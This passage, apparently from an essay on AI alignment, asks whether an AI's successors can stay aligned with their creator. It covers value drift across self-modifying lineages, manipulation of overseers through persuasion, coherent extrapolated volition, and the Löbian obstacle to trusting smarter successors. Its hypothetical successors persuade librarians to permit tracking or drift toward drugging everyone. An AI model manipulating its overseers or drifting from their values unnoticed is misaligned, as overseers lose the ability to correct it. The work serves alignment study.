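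Concepts also change as an agent learns. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong, an AI researcher, says that when the model of the world behind a concept changes, the concept can sometimes be extrapolated in one clear way and sometimes in several. He places everything from visiting an unfamiliar place to adopting a new ontology on a single continuum, which leaves no natural point where learning stops and a change of goals begins.

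*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems make this worse, because their deployment changes what value terms mean. It claims that once AI systems generate misinformation, "helpfulness" is no longer the same concept. This seems a bit strong, since one could equally say that the old concept now requires different behaviour. But the disagreement is a problem for the structure test, because it is about whether the end has changed.

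### The four cases under the five tests

The table assumes that the librarians' prejudice is a basic preference, that the successor dropped it without asking, and that nobody approved the new reading of "wellbeing".

| What the successor does | Outcome | Endorsement | Idealised endorsement | Process | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends texts after learning that nobody opens letters | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned, if the librarians let it choose its methods | Aligned |
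| Drops the prejudice | Misaligned | Misaligned, unless the librarians already want to be fairer | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Reads "wellbeing" as "reported satisfaction" | Misaligned | Misaligned | Probably misaligned | Misaligned | Unclear |
| Persuades the librarians to allow tracking | Misaligned by their old values, aligned by their new ones | Misaligned before the persuasion, aligned after it | Depends on whether their reasons would survive reflection | Aligned on paper | Misaligned |

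The text-message case is easy to judge because the successor shares the librarians' goal and has more knowledge of how to achieve it. Only the process test leaves any doubt, since the librarians might have reserved the choice of method for themselves.

The tests give different results for dropping the prejudice because most of them start from what the librarians value or permit now. This split largely depends on the assumption that the prejudice is a basic preference. If the librarians discount these loans only because they wrongly believe the books go unread, the successor has learned a fact, as it did about the letters. The change would then pass every test except perhaps the process test, which still requires permission.

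The successor could simply ask the librarians. The AI company Anthropic takes roughly this approach in its guidance for its model Claude. The company hopes that if Claude comes to understand ethics better than people do, it can help them understand it better too, but for now it wants Claude to defer heavily to its guidance. The main exceptions are cases where deferring risks a flagrant and serious moral violation that senior Anthropic staff would readily recognise. A successor following this policy would tell the librarians that their counting rule is unfair, then wait for an answer. This satisfies the process test, but the people disadvantaged by the rule keep getting fewer books in the meantime.

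That cost is easy to overlook if fidelity is the only standard. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes in people's values and preventing legitimate ones. A successor that copied the prejudice perfectly, and ran the library so well that nobody thought about it again, would prevent a legitimate change.

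The "wellbeing" case produces more agreement. Suppose 60 readers report a satisfaction of 8 out of 10 and 40 report a 3, for an average of 6. If the successor makes the library so unpleasant for the unhappy readers that they stop coming, the average rises to 8, although no one is better off. The librarians would reject this if they saw it. The entry for idealised endorsement includes a "probably" because some people think wellbeing consists in being satisfied with one's life, and the librarians might come to agree after careful reflection, though they would hardly come to endorse driving readers away. The structure test gives no clear answer, because the successor can describe its new reading as a discovery about what wellbeing is.

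If the successor persuades the librarians to change their values, the tests can give different results depending on whether they use the old values or the new ones. Using the old values would rule out ever learning from a good argument, while using the new ones would reward any persuasion that works. One option is to judge the means of persuasion. Anthropic's guidance defines manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments are legitimate, as are accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. The process test could then count an approval only if the successor obtained it by legitimate means and the librarians could have ended the conversations whenever they liked.

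This is an improvement, although the definition depends largely on the word "illegitimate". A successor could also be selective about which true evidence it presents. Pu and colleagues cite simulated interactions in which training on user feedback rewarded manipulation, so the risk isn't purely hypothetical.

### Why approval at every step is not enough

A self-improving AI makes many changes, and even if every change passes, the lineage can still end with an AI the first creator would hate. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the standard illustration in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be very much a pacifist, and the money could save lives, so he takes the pill. Then he gets the same offer.

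The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and no more. But after five pills he is a 95% Gandhi, who minds murder slightly less, and that Gandhi decides about the sixth. Suppose each Gandhi is comfortable with a version of himself up to 5 points less reluctant to murder. The 95% Gandhi goes down to 90%, the 90% Gandhi goes down to 85%, and after 100 pills he has $100 million and no reluctance at all. The Gandhi at each step approved the next pill, but the original would have been horrified by the result. If A accepts B as a successor, and B accepts C, it doesn't follow that A would accept C.

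*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* applies the story to an AI that improves itself. The AI is confident that it would still obey some constraint perfectly at 95% of its present adherence, so it lowers its adherence to that level to gain performance. Its next version does the same, which leaves adherence at 0.95² = 90.25% of the original level. If this continues, adherence falls below half at the 14th step and below a tenth at the 45th. According to the essay, this happens because the AI doesn't foresee that changing a parameter will make its next version more willing to change it further.

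Better foresight would help a lot. Suppose each Gandhi could predict all the later ones exactly and judged a pill by where it would eventually lead. A Gandhi at 5% or below would still go to 0. A Gandhi at 6% would refuse the next pill, because it would eventually take him down 6 points, to 0. Gandhis from 7% to 11% could therefore safely go down to 6%, and a Gandhi at 12% would refuse. This pattern would continue, with a stopping point at every multiple of 6. The original Gandhi would take four pills and stop at 96%.

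So the endorsement test can still work over a long chain of successors if "fully informed" includes knowing what every later successor will do. The Gandhi at 96% stops only because he correctly expects the one at 95% to continue to 90%. But a creator will often find it hard to predict a successor smarter than itself.

Keeping humans in charge of approval removes part of the problem, since the librarians don't take the pills. But if they compare each version only with the one before, and pass anything within 5 points, the lineage drifts in the same way. Their standards may also shift as they get used to each version. The standards of automated judges can shift too. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which an evaluator evolved together with the skills it was judging. When the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed anchors, a measure of report quality passed almost every case, while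 a separate skill score improved.

### Comparing with the start, and fixing limits in advance

An obvious remedy is to compare each successor with the first creator's standard. Let ε be the largest acceptable difference between two sets of values, by some measure. If each successor only has to be within ε of the one before, the total difference can reach *n*ε after *n* steps. Requiring every successor to be within ε of the first creator's standard keeps the total difference from exceeding ε.

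Some systems already make this kind of comparison. Pu and colleagues describe ReSI, a method that trains a model in several rounds. It considers only candidates that meet thresholds for following instructions and complying with harmless requests, which are set relative to the *initial* model, and promotes the one with the largest gain in safety. The four models in the study went through only one to three accepted rounds, so this is little evidence about long lineages.

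The right standard for the librarians is their own values, because their first AI may have got those values wrong. The comparison also requires a way to measure *d* between minds that may describe the world in different terms. Like the outcome test, it has the drawback of blocking any improvement on the first creator's values that is larger than ε.

The librarians could allow for this by updating the standard whenever they authorise a change of goals. Pu and colleagues recommend something similar, with stable reference tests and a record of authorised changes. But if each authorised change resets the standard, the librarians are again judging each change only against the last version they approved. The record helps only if someone regularly checks whether the changes are acceptable in total.

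Alexander proposes fixing a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, which here means an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. The 95% Gandhi would want to move the fence to 90%, so it has to be out of his control. That is a good reason to keep approval and recovery outside what a candidate can modify, as Pu and colleagues recommend.

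It is hard to set a limit on how far an AI's values may change. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* argues that limiting the size of each change isn't enough, because small changes can also lead to further drift. Forbidding two changes in a row to the same parameter doesn't work either, since the effect of one change may appear ten versions later. The parameter that matters might not correspond to any human concept, in which case nobody would know where to set the limit.

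A reader of that essay objects that almost any AI would want to avoid value drift, so humans needn't solve the problem in advance. The author largely agrees about the motive, but replies that an AI of roughly human intelligence could wrongly think a small change to a value was safe. This seems true of Gandhi too, who never wanted to become a murderer. Another reader suggests that values sometimes drift because an agent is making them consistent with one another, in which case the original value was the mistake. A fixed limit would block this kind of change as well.

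### Values that drop out of a large decision

An approval can also go wrong in a single step, because the creator forgot something. *Value drift threat models* imagines an AI with a thousand values, one of which is care for humans. Like a person, it is a bounded agent, meaning that it has limited capacity to think and can't consider everything it cares about in each choice. This usually does little harm when its effect on the world comes from many unrelated decisions. But when one decision settles everything, or many decisions share the same blind spot, the agent is virtually guaranteed to leave something out, according to the essay.

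Suppose the agent has a thousand values and a 1 in 100 chance of overlooking each one in any given decision, independently of the others. Over a thousand small decisions, it would overlook care for humans about 10 times. But if it makes a single decision that fixes all of its successor's values, the chance that it overlooks none of the thousand is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The independence assumption is unrealistic, and the agent would presumably be less likely to overlook the values it holds most strongly.

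The omissions are probably systematic. The essay observes that people care about things like fun, but tend to leave them out when they write moral philosophy and have to justify every thought to others. An AI that writes a specification for its successor may have a similar bias towards values that are easy to state.

A reader named Justis disputes the claim that an omission is virtually guaranteed. In Justis's example, an omnipotent being asks someone whether to destroy everything. The decision is enormous, but the person only has to say no. The author replies that this is easy because refusing leaves many other options open. It would be harder to decide whether to guarantee forever that humans exist, given a definition of "human" that seems nearly right. Justis has shown that the general claim is too strong, but building a successor looks more like the second decision, unless the creator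 can still change the successor afterwards.

Through this mechanism, a creator can approve a successor without giving informed endorsement. Its approval is sincere and nobody has deceived it, but it would have refused if someone had reminded it of the missing value. The divergence therefore fails the endorsement test, though it may pass the authorisation part of the process test. Comparing the successor with a written standard won't help if the creator wrote the standard around the same time. A better standard would draw on many decisions that the creator made at different times, when it had different values in mind.

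### What a creator can check before deployment

The process test is the easiest to apply in advance. Before the librarians let a successor run the library, they can confirm who approved it, inspect the record of changes and practise restoring the old version. A successful practice run doesn't mean that everything the successor does can be reversed. For example, restoring the old version wouldn't make readers' borrowing records private again after a leak.

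Researchers could apply the structure test in advance to an agent that stored its ends separately from its beliefs, in terms they understood. Current language models don't store their ends this way, so for now researchers would have to infer them from a model's behaviour and from partial evidence about its internals.

Before deployment, the librarians can give only a weaker form of endorsement, by saying whether they accept the change as described to them, without full information. They can't complete an idealised reflection before or after deployment. Thinking for longer improves their estimate, but they can never check it against the true answer.

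Before deployment, the outcome test can only give a forecast, and the actual result may not be known until long afterwards. In one example in *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification*, an AI gradually comes to understand human wellbeing mainly as neurochemistry. It does nothing objectionable for many versions. Then it becomes able to give everyone a drug that keeps them permanently euphoric. Until then, anyone measuring *L* from its behaviour would have found no loss.

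Hindsight is also hard to interpret when persuasion is involved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, uses later regret as a sign that an AI distorted someone's values. Its classification instructions require the person to connect the regret to the AI's influence, for example by saying that it talked them into a moral position that isn't really theirs, rather than just regret an action. A new position that fits the person's deeper commitments suggests legitimate development instead.

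These criteria are sensible for spotting persuasion that wore off, but they miss persuasion that worked completely, because the person then has no regrets to report. Years later, the librarians who came to accept tracking might say they were glad to have changed their minds, whether the successor had convinced them with good arguments or worn them down. They could more easily tell which had happened if they had written down their views on privacy beforehand, and if someone who took no part in the conversations read both the old views and the arguments.

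## Whether the creator's own values give a fixed standard

Judging a successor by what its creator would value after careful reflection assumes that the reflection leads somewhere in particular. If it doesn't, there is a fairly direct argument that alignment has no ceiling:

1. An aligned successor serves its creator's idealised values.
2. Idealised values come from reflection, which never finishes, because there is always another fact to learn or argument to consider.
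3. So whatever values a successor serves, another successor could serve the values that further reflection would produce, and it would be better aligned.

This argument, like the one about copying, is a reconstruction. Its third step doesn't follow from the other two. Reflection could go on forever and change very little, or it could change people's values without improving them. It could also lead the same people to different values, depending on how they reflected.

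### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known attempt to make idealised values a target for AI. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want under better conditions, such as knowing more. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

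For humanity as a whole, the better conditions are that people know more, think faster, are more like the people they wish they were, and have grown up further together. Yudkowsky includes the last condition because people develop their values partly by dealing with each other, and he doesn't want to predict what someone would become in isolation. The AI would act on its predictions only where "the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and people's wishes support each other.

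Yudkowsky describes three things that make such a prediction a worse guide. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they had one but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He changed his mind about such rules while writing, and decided that they might not belong in the AI's initial design. If there is too much spread and muddle, he thinks the AI should wait, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

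So the proposal assumes less convergence than its name suggests. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's idea, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but never agree on the best pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the first outcome and leave the toppings alone. If a method of extrapolation found no agreement even about the paperclips, the designers should suspect that the method was silly. This is reasonable, but the designers would then be choosing the method partly by its results, which makes agreement in those results weaker evidence that people's values converge.

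Yudkowsky also allows for more than one endpoint. The AI would start with its programmers' definition of volition, use it to work out which definition people would prefer, and switch to that one. Different starting definitions might all lead to the same final one, or to several, each of which the AI would keep once it had adopted it. If several are good enough, Yudkowsky doesn't mind which one humanity gets, as long as the future is a nice place to live. This is sensible for someone designing a future, but it doesn't provide a single highest level of alignment.

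A reader's comment in the online discussion *CEV* argues that extrapolating people's wishes further makes agreement less likely, because people's ideas of who they wish they were differ widely. The commenter would combine people's wishes first and extrapolate the result. If this gives a different answer from extrapolating each person's wishes first, the standard depends partly on which order the designers choose.

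### Conflicts inside one person

A single person's values may conflict. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Jan Kulveit and a co-author model a person as parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, plus a mechanism that turns those goals into actions. "What the person wants" could then mean the parts' goals, the mechanism's output, or the output a better mechanism would produce.

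They give an example of how each of the first two readings can go wrong. If you ask an AI to help you be more productive at work, one that follows only the request could make you stop caring about your friends, family, sports and art. If you ask for a nice holiday destination for you and your partner, an AI that looks past the request to the parts might simulate years of your inner dialogue, conclude that you really want to break up, and book somewhere horrible to start the argument.

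Less drastic methods can also disagree. Suppose a librarian wants many readers, a quiet building and low costs, and scores three plans from 0 to 10 on each:

| Plan | Many readers | Quiet | Low costs | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 1 |

Plan A wins if the AI picks the highest total, and plan B wins if it protects whichever wish does worst. If each wish gets one vote, plan C beats each of the others by two votes to one, because it is the quietest and cheapest. No plan is worse than another in every way, so none can be ruled out on that basis. The librarian's wishes are the same throughout, so the result depends on the method used to combine them.

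Kulveit and his co-author think the AI would face the same problem if it asked her which method she prefers, because preferences about methods can conflict too. They suspect that many combinations of preferences and methods are stable, possibly infinitely many. Giving every part more time to think may not be neutral either, since values that are easy to compute could gain influence over values that are hard to compute. They also cite a theorem by Critch about a machine that serves several players with different beliefs. If the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse, it tends over time to favour whichever player's beliefs best predict what the machine observes. A wish could therefore lose influence because it came with inaccurate beliefs about the world, however much the person cared about it.

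They conclude that when methods are poorly understood, the result may depend much more on the method than on what the person originally wanted. This seems plausible, although they only give illustrations and don't measure how often it would happen. Even badly conflicting wishes rule some things out. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences. A helper could let the person choose from all three, or serve the one they would enjoy most, but it clearly shouldn't serve green peppers, which they like less than any of the three.

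An AI might find it easier than a human to set a standard for its successor. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an imaginary robot with a slot in its code that contains the goal of maximising paperclips. Engineers could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence while checking that the contents of the slot stayed the same. Humans have no such slot, and if a person's true values are by definition whatever the right kind of reflection would produce, it is circular to identify the right kind by whether it preserves those values. A lineage of such robots could have an exact standard at every step except the first, where humans set the goal.

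### What ants could ask of humans

A creator's values may also not cover options that the creator can't understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this by supposing that ants had somehow aligned humans with their interests. The humans are aligned if they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what humans think is good for ants. Conitzer imagines seven short memoirs by these humans and assumes in each that the alignment technique worked.

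In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, they don't know what to do. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like, but their motive is the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony. They breed anteaters on huge farms, drop them next to colonies and kill them there. The ants couldn't have predicted this, and nobody could have made them understand what a farm is.

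The next three memoirs restrict the humans more carefully. In one, the humans study the world in their free time and identify a fungus that is killing the ants, but they still do only their old jobs for the ants. In another, they can only pass on information. They can tell the ants where food is but can't explain what an infectious disease is. In the fifth, they can act on their theories, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

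In the sixth memoir, the ant hill is sacred and the humans may do anything else. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth. The ants are safe, but they can never live on another planet, even if they would have liked to and needed only a slightly different hill. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this, and there are many theories about how to interpret the ants.

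Many of the ants' losses to the fungus result from limits on the humans' methods. An ant doesn't have to understand an antifungal to prefer a living colony, so its existing values already favour using one, though the anteater farms show why the ants might not want to allow every method that works. Space travel is different because the ants have no wish for or against it. Conitzer doubts that it is meaningful to ask what they would want, since an ant that could understand the question would have to be a different kind of creature. If the Council decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, he thinks it would mostly be acting on its own view of what is good for them. The ants' values don't cover such questions, so the humans can't settle them by being faithful to those values.

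The analogy applies only to an AI that is as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will never get that far ahead, in which case people could still contribute to its decisions with a lot of effort and help. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this. Building the superintelligence through a less capable AI might help a bit, but he expects that AI to know about as little as we do about how things look to its successor.

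Moral realism, the view that there are facts about what is right and wrong, offers another way to fix the standard. If it is true, a superintelligence might discover what to do where its creator's concepts don't settle the question. But the standard would then come from the moral facts, and the creator might not like it. Conitzer asks whether we would accept it if the right thing were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

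### Standards that are fixed, approached or unsettled

If the librarians would reach the same values however they reflected, and would do so in a finite time, then alignment has a fixed upper bound, which is an exact match with those values. The AI's successors may still fall short of that bound if no agent can copy values exactly.

Reflection might instead approach a set of values without ever reaching it. Suppose a read loan is worth 1 point, and the librarians reconsider every year how much an unread loan is worth. Their answers are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25, 0.225 and so on, halving the distance to 0.2 each time. They never reach 0.2, but it is still the standard, and a successor that used it would be perfectly aligned on this question.

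The librarians' decisions can settle long before their values do. Their choice between two lending plans depended on whether an unread loan is worth more than 0.4. They would choose the plan with many unread loans after the first year, have no preference after the second, and choose the plan with none every year from then on. A successor that values unread loans at 0.3 would make the same choice here as one with perfect values. So reflection can continue forever even though this decision can't be improved any further. The librarians may not know that they have reached this point, because next year's reading could always surprise them.

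In the remaining case, the standard never settles, or it splits. If the librarians' answer alternated between 0.2 and 0.6 forever, a successor that always chose the plan with no unread loans would be aligned one year and misaligned the next, without having changed. Carlsmith describes how a split could happen. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether their ideal self has read it. They would see its effect as brainwashing before reading it, but as insight afterwards. Carlsmith considers settling this by a procedure that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by their idealised attitudes, and finds problems with all three.

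### Two successors with no common scale

The librarians' reflection could split over privacy. Suppose they would come to care most about privacy if they started by reading histories of surveillance, and most about good recommendations if they started by interviewing readers whose lives had been changed by a book. Further reflection never brings the two sets of values together. Each set scores four possible successors out of 100:

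| Successor | Score after starting with the histories | Score after starting with the interviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| P | 90 | 60 |
| Q | 60 | 90 |
| R | 50 | 50 |
| S | 95 | 92 |

P is better aligned than Q by one set of values and worse by the other, but this doesn't make them equally aligned. Suppose the librarians improve P so that it scores 91 and 61. The new version is better aligned than P, so if P and Q were equally aligned, it would also be better aligned than Q. But it still scores 29 points lower than Q after the interviews. P and Q are therefore incomparable, and successors can't all be ranked on a single scale of alignment.

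The librarians could create a single scale by averaging the two scores, which gives P and Q 75 each. But this assumes both sets of values count equally. If the values from the histories count for 60%, P gets 78 and Q gets 72. Choosing the weights requires another method for resolving conflicts, and further reflection on the weights might also lead to more than one answer.

Incomparable successors don't by themselves show that alignment can improve forever. If nobody could build S, or anything else that beat P or Q by both sets of values, then the librarians would have two tops, P and Q, since neither could be improved on without a loss by at least one set of values. Alignment would have no top only if there were an endless series of successors, each better than the last by every set of values that counts, and no final set of values that they were all approaching.

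A successor might also do best by leaving the choice to the librarians. Carlsmith concludes that your hypothetical selves can't tell you what to value unless you choose to let them, so you partly have to create your values yourself. If he is right, some of the standard doesn't exist until the creator decides. Yudkowsky likewise wants the AI to keep options open where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet. A reader of *The self-unalignment problem* argues that thinking and arguing about values is one of the things humans value. A successor that finished the librarians' reflection for them would deprive them of some of that activity, even if it got the right answer.

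### How much an open-ended standard would excuse

One system can be better aligned than another even if alignment has no upper bound, just as 3 is less than 7 even though there is no largest number. Successor R is worse than the other three by both sets of values, and it would still be worse if the librarians could keep building better successors forever. An AI that turned its readers into paperclips would presumably be badly aligned by any values the librarians might come to hold. So the lack of an upper bound is no reason to worry less about a badly aligned AI.

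A more serious worry is that an open-ended standard could excuse any change. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of complicated patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, computing something that the present Joe can't understand and that probably isn't conscious. Galaxy Joe warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He would give the same warning whether he had discovered something precious or his values had gone badly wrong. If a successor can always appeal to reflection that its creator hasn't done, the creator can never show that a change was misaligned.

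The creator could demand a veto, but this would also block moral progress. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build an AI to carry out their extrapolated volition and are horrified to see that nobody in its planned future dies gloriously in battle.

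One compromise is to restrict which causes of change count as reflection. Arbital counts learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better. It doesn't count whatever a civilisation happens to believe in a thousand years, because by then everyone might have accidentally made themselves blissful while modifying their own brains. This restriction would exclude value drift caused by copying errors, however much the successor liked its new values. But it wouldn't exclude every suspicious change, since the novel that turns altruists into egoists could count as an argument. Arbital also concedes that even "know more" seems to be value-laden.

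So anyone who claims that alignment has no ceiling has to explain what makes later values better than earlier ones, in terms the creator has reason to accept, and show that such improvements never run out. To defend a single maximum, one has to show that all reasonable ways of reflecting lead to the same values. In Conitzer's case, this has to hold even when the creator can't understand the options. A successor that defends its own new values should be able to identify the facts or arguments that changed them, and to describe a change that it would have counted as a mistake.

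## Whether a creator can trust a successor it cannot predict

A creator deciding whether to build a smarter successor can't base the decision on a detailed prediction of what the successor will do. Anyone who could predict every move of a strong chess engine could play as well as the engine by making those moves. The Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, extends this to agents in general. The creator therefore has to base its trust on general properties of the successor.

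A creator can sometimes trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict, if it knows the successor's goal and knows that it reasons reliably. A beginner can't guess a chess engine's next move but can be very confident that it will win, because they know that it aims for checkmate and searches well. Similarly, a library's AI could expect a smarter successor to get more books to readers if it knew that the successor had this goal and reasoned reliably. Even if the AI copies its goal perfectly, it still has to establish that the successor's reasoning is reliable, which is difficult even when both reason by exactly the same rules.

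### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013. They considered agents that use a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Such an agent takes an action only after proving in that system that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing important.

Suppose the library's AI and the faster successor it is considering both use the formal system T. By reading the successor's code, the AI can prove that the successor will act only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. To conclude that everything the successor does will *be* safe, the AI also needs the premise that whatever T proves about safety is true. It could avoid this premise by checking each of the successor's proofs itself, but then it would have to know in advance which proofs the successor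 would find.

The AI can't prove the premise in T because of a theorem by the mathematician Martin Löb. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement φ and any system T that can do basic arithmetic, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ. A system that proved, for every statement φ, that φ is true if the system proves it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The reason involves a self-referential sentence. Let L be "If T proves this sentence, then φ is true", and suppose T proves that if T proves φ, then φ is true.

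1. If T proves L, then T can also prove that it has proved L. Together with L, this gives φ. So if T proves L, T proves φ.
2. T can reproduce the reasoning in step 1. Since it also vouches for its proofs of φ, it proves that if T proves L, then φ is true.
3. This is exactly what L states, so T has now proved L.
4. T can prove that it has proved L, and by step 2 this gives φ.

The argument works for any φ, so if the AI's system could prove that all of its own proofs were sound, the AI could prove that burning down the library was safe.

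Löb's theorem doesn't show that T is unreliable. T may never prove anything false, and the AI's designers may be quite sure of this. But the AI can't prove this, and it acts only on what it can prove.

The designers could give the AI a stronger system, T₁, which consists of T and the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An AI that uses T₁ can accept a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T₁, because Löb's theorem applies to T₁ as well. Each AI in the lineage can therefore accept only a successor with a weaker system than its own. If T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on, a lineage that starts with T₁₀₀ reaches T after 100 steps and has no numbered systems left. Starting with a system stronger than all the numbered ones doesn't avoid this, because the successor has to use some weaker system, perhaps the millionth, and only finitely many steps remain from there.

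Each successor would also be worse at mathematics than its creator, because it would be unable to prove some things its creator could. One example involves the hydra game, in which a player chops heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whichever heads they choose. Standard arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. A creator that also assumes that whatever standard arithmetic proves is true could prove it for all heights, but a successor without that assumption could not.

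One proposal gets around the obstacle by leaving the length of the countdown unspecified. The designers add a symbol *k* to the system, which stands for an unspecified whole number. They also add a rule that if *k* is above zero, whatever the system proves is true once *k* − 1 replaces *k*. Suppose the successor proves that an action will keep the library safe for *k* steps. Its creator, using the same system, can conclude that the action will keep the library safe for *k* − 1 steps if *k* is above zero. The system can't prove that *k* is above zero, so the rule never gives it an unconditional guarantee that its own proofs are correct, and Löb's argument doesn't apply. Mathematicians working outside the system can show that *k* could be as large as they like without causing a contradiction.

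With this rule, a creator and its successor can use equally strong systems. But it's hard to say what it would mean for an agent to believe this, since *k* doesn't measure anything in the world. The proposal shows that the obstacle isn't absolute, but it doesn't describe a plausible way for a real agent to reason.

### Trust without proof

Agents that don't insist on proof may be able to avoid the problem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it doesn't prefer to modify the other. A design tiles if earlier versions of the agent trust later ones, so that the design repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

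The definition also covers trust between humans and AIs. Humans trust an AI if they have no reason to wish they had built it differently. An AI trusts humans if it is content to let them shut it down or modify it, which is part of corrigibility.

Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are available. If the librarians could change only the font on the AI's screen, they might "trust" a terrible AI because no font would make it better. Trust also depends on what the trusting agent expects, so it doesn't guarantee that things will go well.

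An agent's way of making decisions can give it a reason to adopt a different one. Suppose a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average, while refusing is worth nothing. But under the most popular decision theories, an agent that sees heads will refuse, because paying at that point only loses money. Before the coin flip, such an agent would want to turn itself into one that pays, so its design doesn't tile.

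Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. It pays the $10 without having to modify itself first.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, which assigns an action to every observation it might make. It picks the policy π with the highest value of

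*E*(*u* | the agent's policy is π),

where *u* is utility and *E* is the average the agent expects, given its initial beliefs. Some policies include self-modification. For example, the agent might rewrite its code today so that it buys more poetry tomorrow. But another policy has the same outward behaviour without the rewrite: the agent only pretends to edit its code, and buys the poetry tomorrow anyway. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on outward behaviour. A fair world can punish agents for walking east, but not for being written in C++. The two policies then score the same, so the agent never strictly prefers the one that includes self-modification.

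They don't find this theorem very satisfying. The agent settles all its decisions in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision it can't predict. They also note that nobody could build a powerful agent that works like this.

In a more realistic version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time, without assuming that it knows what it will do elsewhere. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there's an 80% chance that it pressed red the first time, it expects $4 from pressing red and $2 from pressing green. It presses red, although pressing green both times would have earned it more. An agent in this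 position has a reason to turn itself into one that chooses its whole policy at once.

The second theorem excludes such cases with a coordination assumption: if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in that policy must also look at least as good by itself. Suppose some self-modification looked strictly better than every alternative. In a fair world, a policy with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification would be just as good overall. By the coordination assumption, its action would look at least as good as the self-modification, which contradicts the supposition. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent already believes its decisions are good.

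Their third theorem fits the Vingean principle better because the agent doesn't know which action it will take later, only that the action will follow from its decision rule. But the theorem assumes that each self-modification changes only one choice and doesn't set off further self-modifications. It also assumes that the agent values "whatever I choose later" at least as highly as the best option it could find by going through the later options itself. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

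*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned set of notes on this theorem, relaxes that last requirement. Suppose the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε. The notes show that

*E*(*u* | modify) ≤ *E*(*u* | best action that doesn't modify) + ε.

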